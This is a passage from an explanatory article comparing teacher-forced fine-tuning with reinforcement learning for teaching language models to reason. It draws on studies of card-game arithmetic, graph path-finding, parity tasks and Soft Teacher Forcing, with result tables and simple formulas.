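Varying the rule during training removes the shortcut. These are the Llama model's success rates on the card game, in percent:

| Training | Training rule | J, Q, K = 5 | J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers only, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| Worked reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
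| Worked reasoning, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| Reinforcement learning after brief fine-tuning | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

Varied rules alone barely helped on the test Chu and colleagues had used, probably because the numbers 11, 12 and 13 were also new. Most of the improvement there came from training on worked reasoning. But Lin and colleagues took that reasoning from a model they had first trained on the same game by reinforcement learning, keeping only its correct solutions. Fine-tuning therefore matched reinforcement learning partly by imitating a model trained that way.

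In other comparisons, training may have stopped too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 20,000 maths problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at maths, but some of its other skills had barely improved or had worsened. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions.

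Repetition seems to help. With the same number of training steps, eight passes over 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on the science test, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. Worked solutions to the number puzzle Countdown also raised the science score, to 53.0%, so the content mattered less than one might expect. But weaker models gained little from the same data and tended to copy only the length of the solutions. The training also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

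*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning usually gets more data than fine-tuning. In the paper's set-up, reinforcement learning used eight attempts per problem, while fine-tuning used one correct solution. Reinforcement learning on maths raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average on twelve general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and ordinary fine-tuning produced a lower average than that.

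When Hou and colleagues fine-tuned on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, the results almost matched those of reinforcement learning. Adding 98,000 incorrect solutions closed the rest of the gap, perhaps because many of them contain useful correct steps. The best mixture beat reinforcement learning. Larger datasets also included more of the rare solution methods, which the researchers think transfer to other subjects.

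These replies are good evidence that teacher forcing doesn't inevitably make a model memorise. They are weaker evidence that developers can skip reinforcement learning, because 90% of the best mixture in the last study came from a copy of the model that had already been trained with it.

### Why longer solutions can be easier to learn from

The most efficient worked solution isn't necessarily the best one to teach. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find the path with the lowest total weight through a graph with nodes arranged in layers. Each training example showed the graph, a series of reasoning steps and the answer.

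The efficient version finds the shortest route to every node in one layer before moving to the next, which takes 33 steps on average. The depth-first version follows one route towards the end, then goes back and revises it whenever it finds a shorter connection, which takes 58.

With the same number of training tokens, the model that learned from depth-first solutions did better on new graphs, despite seeing about a third fewer examples. Its lead was larger when the number of graphs was equal. Models that had to answer without writing any steps could not solve large new graphs.

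Length alone doesn't explain the result. Writing every efficient step twice in a row produced even longer solutions but slightly lower accuracy. When the repetitions came at random points, the model often got stuck in loops. When it always chose the most probable token, it averaged 231 steps and found the optimal route only 18% of the time.

Alberghi and colleagues suggest that depth-first solutions help because each step usually extends the route just written, which makes the next token easier to predict. Their models were most confident on these solutions. This confidence could be a result of good learning as well as a cause, and the study used one small type of network. But the explanation fits the Sudoku experiments, where teacher forcing worked much better once each cell followed from the cells already filled.

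### Learning which nodes occur together

A theoretical argument for reinforcement learning is that example paths teach a model which nodes occur together, but not everything that can be reached. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, studied models that receive a start and a destination in a fixed network and must write a path. The models know the network only from example paths, such as these:

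```
A → B → C
C → D
A → E
```

To get from A to D, a model has to join the first two paths. In the simplified one-layer transformer that they analysed, the score for each possible next node is

score(next) = M(current, next) + V(destination, next)

Training raises M for edges that appear in the examples and V for nodes that appear on the way to a given destination. Node B never appears on the way to D, so training lowers V(D, B) as well as V(D, E), and the model has no reliable basis for choosing B over E at A. In experiments, the accuracy of trained transformers also dropped sharply when the path from start to destination could be formed only by joining separate examples. Yet Wang and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can represent the complete solution, so the difficulty is again in learning it.

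Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, extended the argument to any model whose prediction depends only on the destination and the current node. If N counts how often each step appears in the training paths, the best fit is

P(next | destination, current) = N(destination, current, next) / N(destination, current)

If seven of ten training paths from A to some destination go through B, the fine-tuned model gives B a probability of 70%. Researchers have concluded from this that fine-tuning memorises co-occurrence.

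That conclusion is stronger than the theorem. Any sufficiently flexible model minimises this loss by copying the frequencies in its data, and the theorem doesn't constrain its predictions for combinations that never appear. A real network's predictions for those combinations depend on how it represents the nodes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues' models found unseen paths in a memorised graph because their embeddings placed connected nodes close together. The simplified transformer can't do this because its fixed embeddings treat all nodes as unrelated.

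### What reinforcement learning gains and loses

The 2025 paper also proves that if a correct path earns 1, an incorrect one earns 0 and there are no other terms, the basic reinforcement learning loss in each round is the same as the fine-tuning loss on the correct paths that the model has just written. The advantage of reinforcement learning must then come from the data, because the model finds correct paths that were not in the original examples as it explores. In experiments on a 100-node graph, further fine-tuning on the old paths lowered accuracy on new pairs of nodes, while reinforcement learning raised it.

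But the model's answers also become less varied. This continued even after every training answer was correct, until the model wrote only one path for each pair, and accuracy on new pairs then began to fall. The usual remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. At a stable solution, any node that keeps a non-zero probability then satisfies

q(next) ∝ q₀(next) × exp(s(next) / λ)

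where q₀ is the starting model's probability for that node, s is the chance that choosing it leads to a correct path, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the only good node starts at 1% and λ is 0.5. Training can raise it to only about 7%. The penalty preserves variety, but it also makes a weak starting model harder to improve.

Q-learning, which trains the model to score each possible step, kept more variety in these experiments. But it needed rewards for individual steps, and accuracy fell to nearly zero when only the finished path earned a reward. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that, in a simple theoretical setting, ordinary reinforcement learning can't make a model more varied than it was before training, even with the penalty.

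### Plans that the model never writes

This supports the common objection that reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions the model already produces occasionally. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows how powerful that strengthening can be. In its experiments, transformers had to decide whether a list of 50 plus and minus signs contained an odd or even number of minuses. This is easy for a model that writes a running result after each sign, but very hard for one that gives the answer directly. A quarter of the training examples included the running results, and the rest gave only the answer.

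After next-token training, the model wrote the long version about a quarter of the time and got the answer right when it did. The rest of the time it guessed. When it always chose the most probable token, it wrote a short guess and scored about 50%, even after more than ten million examples. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 100% almost immediately.

A simplified calculation explains the speed. Suppose all the long answers are correct but only half of the short ones are, and each round trains the model only on its correct answers. The ratio of long to short answers then doubles every round, from 1:3 to 2:3 and then 4:3. But if the model never wrote a long answer, the ratio would stay at zero.

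*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested that case on path-star graphs with ten paths of ten nodes. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model could reason in writing before it answered, and it was rewarded only for a completely correct path. It never earned a reward. A model that followed edges perfectly would be right a tenth of the time by choosing a path at random, so the lack of rewards means that this model couldn't reliably follow edges.

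Ordinary reinforcement learning never began to improve the model. Three methods designed for rare rewards also failed, including two that score the intermediate steps. Such methods usually score a step by checking whether continuing from it leads to a correct answer, and the model's continuations never did. Prakash and Buvanesh also scored the steps with stronger models that solved 65% to 85% of these graphs, but training still failed.

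Changing the training data worked after changes to the algorithm had failed. When half of the training graphs had five paths of five nodes, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning also solved the hard graphs. Graphs that were too easy did not help. When the training data included graphs with only two paths, the model often explored two branches of a ten-path graph and then stopped. Training on a mixture of all the sizes worked, so there was no need to know the right size in advance.

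The objection therefore holds if the model trains on only one hard task, but a developer can often add easier ones. In Frydenlund's work, mixing path lengths helped teacher-forced models in much the same way.

### Methods between the two

On-policy distillation combines the model's own attempts with feedback on every token. A student model writes a solution, and a stronger teacher model gives its own next-token probabilities at each position. If S(v) and T(v) are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token v after the same prefix, a common loss is

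Loss = Σᵢ Σᵥ S(v) × log(S(v) / T(v))

Suppose the student begins the card problem with "10 + 4", while the written solution begins with "10 × 3". Scheduled sampling would still take its target from the written solution. A good teacher, like the expert in DAgger, would respond to the student's attempt and favour continuing with "× 3 + 2". The student can also learn from an attempt that fails. But the method needs a teacher that can already solve the problem and still makes sensible predictions after the student's mistakes.

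Soft Teacher Forcing, which Fahes and colleagues introduced in October 2026, keeps the written solution and needs no teacher. It has three steps:

1. The model reads the correct solution and predicts every token in one parallel pass.
2. Each prediction becomes a soft token, an average of the possible tokens' embeddings weighted by their probabilities.
3. The model trains on a mixture of the correct tokens and the soft ones, with the usual correct targets.

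If the model gives the correct token 60% and the mixture is half soft, the input contains 80% of the correct token's embedding and 20% of others. The proportion varies at random between training steps and is usually close to all soft or all correct. These are the accuracies, in percent, of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on the harder MATH:

| Training on worked solutions | GSM8K | MATH |
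|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 44.7 | 14.4 |
| Scheduled sampling | 46.4 | 15.0 |
| Soft Teacher Forcing | 49.3 | 16.2 |

On GSM8K, the method improved all seven models tested, by 2.1 to 4.1 points. Adding random noise to the correct embeddings reached at most 45.6% with the same Gemma model, so the model's own predictions seem to matter. The extra pass lengthens training by 42%, and the tests covered only maths and models of up to nine billion parameters.

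The method probably reduces exposure bias only a little, because the model makes each soft prediction after a correct prefix and never continues from a long mistaken solution. Computing each soft token from the previous one made the results worse on long sequences. Blurring the previous token could also weaken a Clever Hans cheat, much as hiding nodes did in the graph puzzle, but nobody has tested this on path-star graphs.

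*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) has the model write out some reasoning before it predicts the next word of an ordinary text, and rewards it if the prediction is right. This gives the model more room to work out hard words. But the model still sees the correct preceding text, so it can earn the reward for a word that follows from a local rule without any useful reasoning.

### What current models' success implies

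The leading language models of late 2026 combine teacher-forced pretraining with reinforcement learning and written reasoning, and they have proved long-open conjectures. So the failures of small models trained from scratch don't establish a limit on what these systems can do.

Written reasoning makes the original graph puzzle much easier, because a model can write out the path backward from the goal before it answers. Pretraining on text with worked solutions can teach it to write such steps, and reinforcement learning can make it use them more often.

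The proofs don't show that teacher forcing alone would have been enough, since the models had all three advantages. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check a formal proof. There is no such test for whether a novel's early chapters prepare for its ending, so a model has to learn more from human examples or from less reliable judgements of its own attempts.
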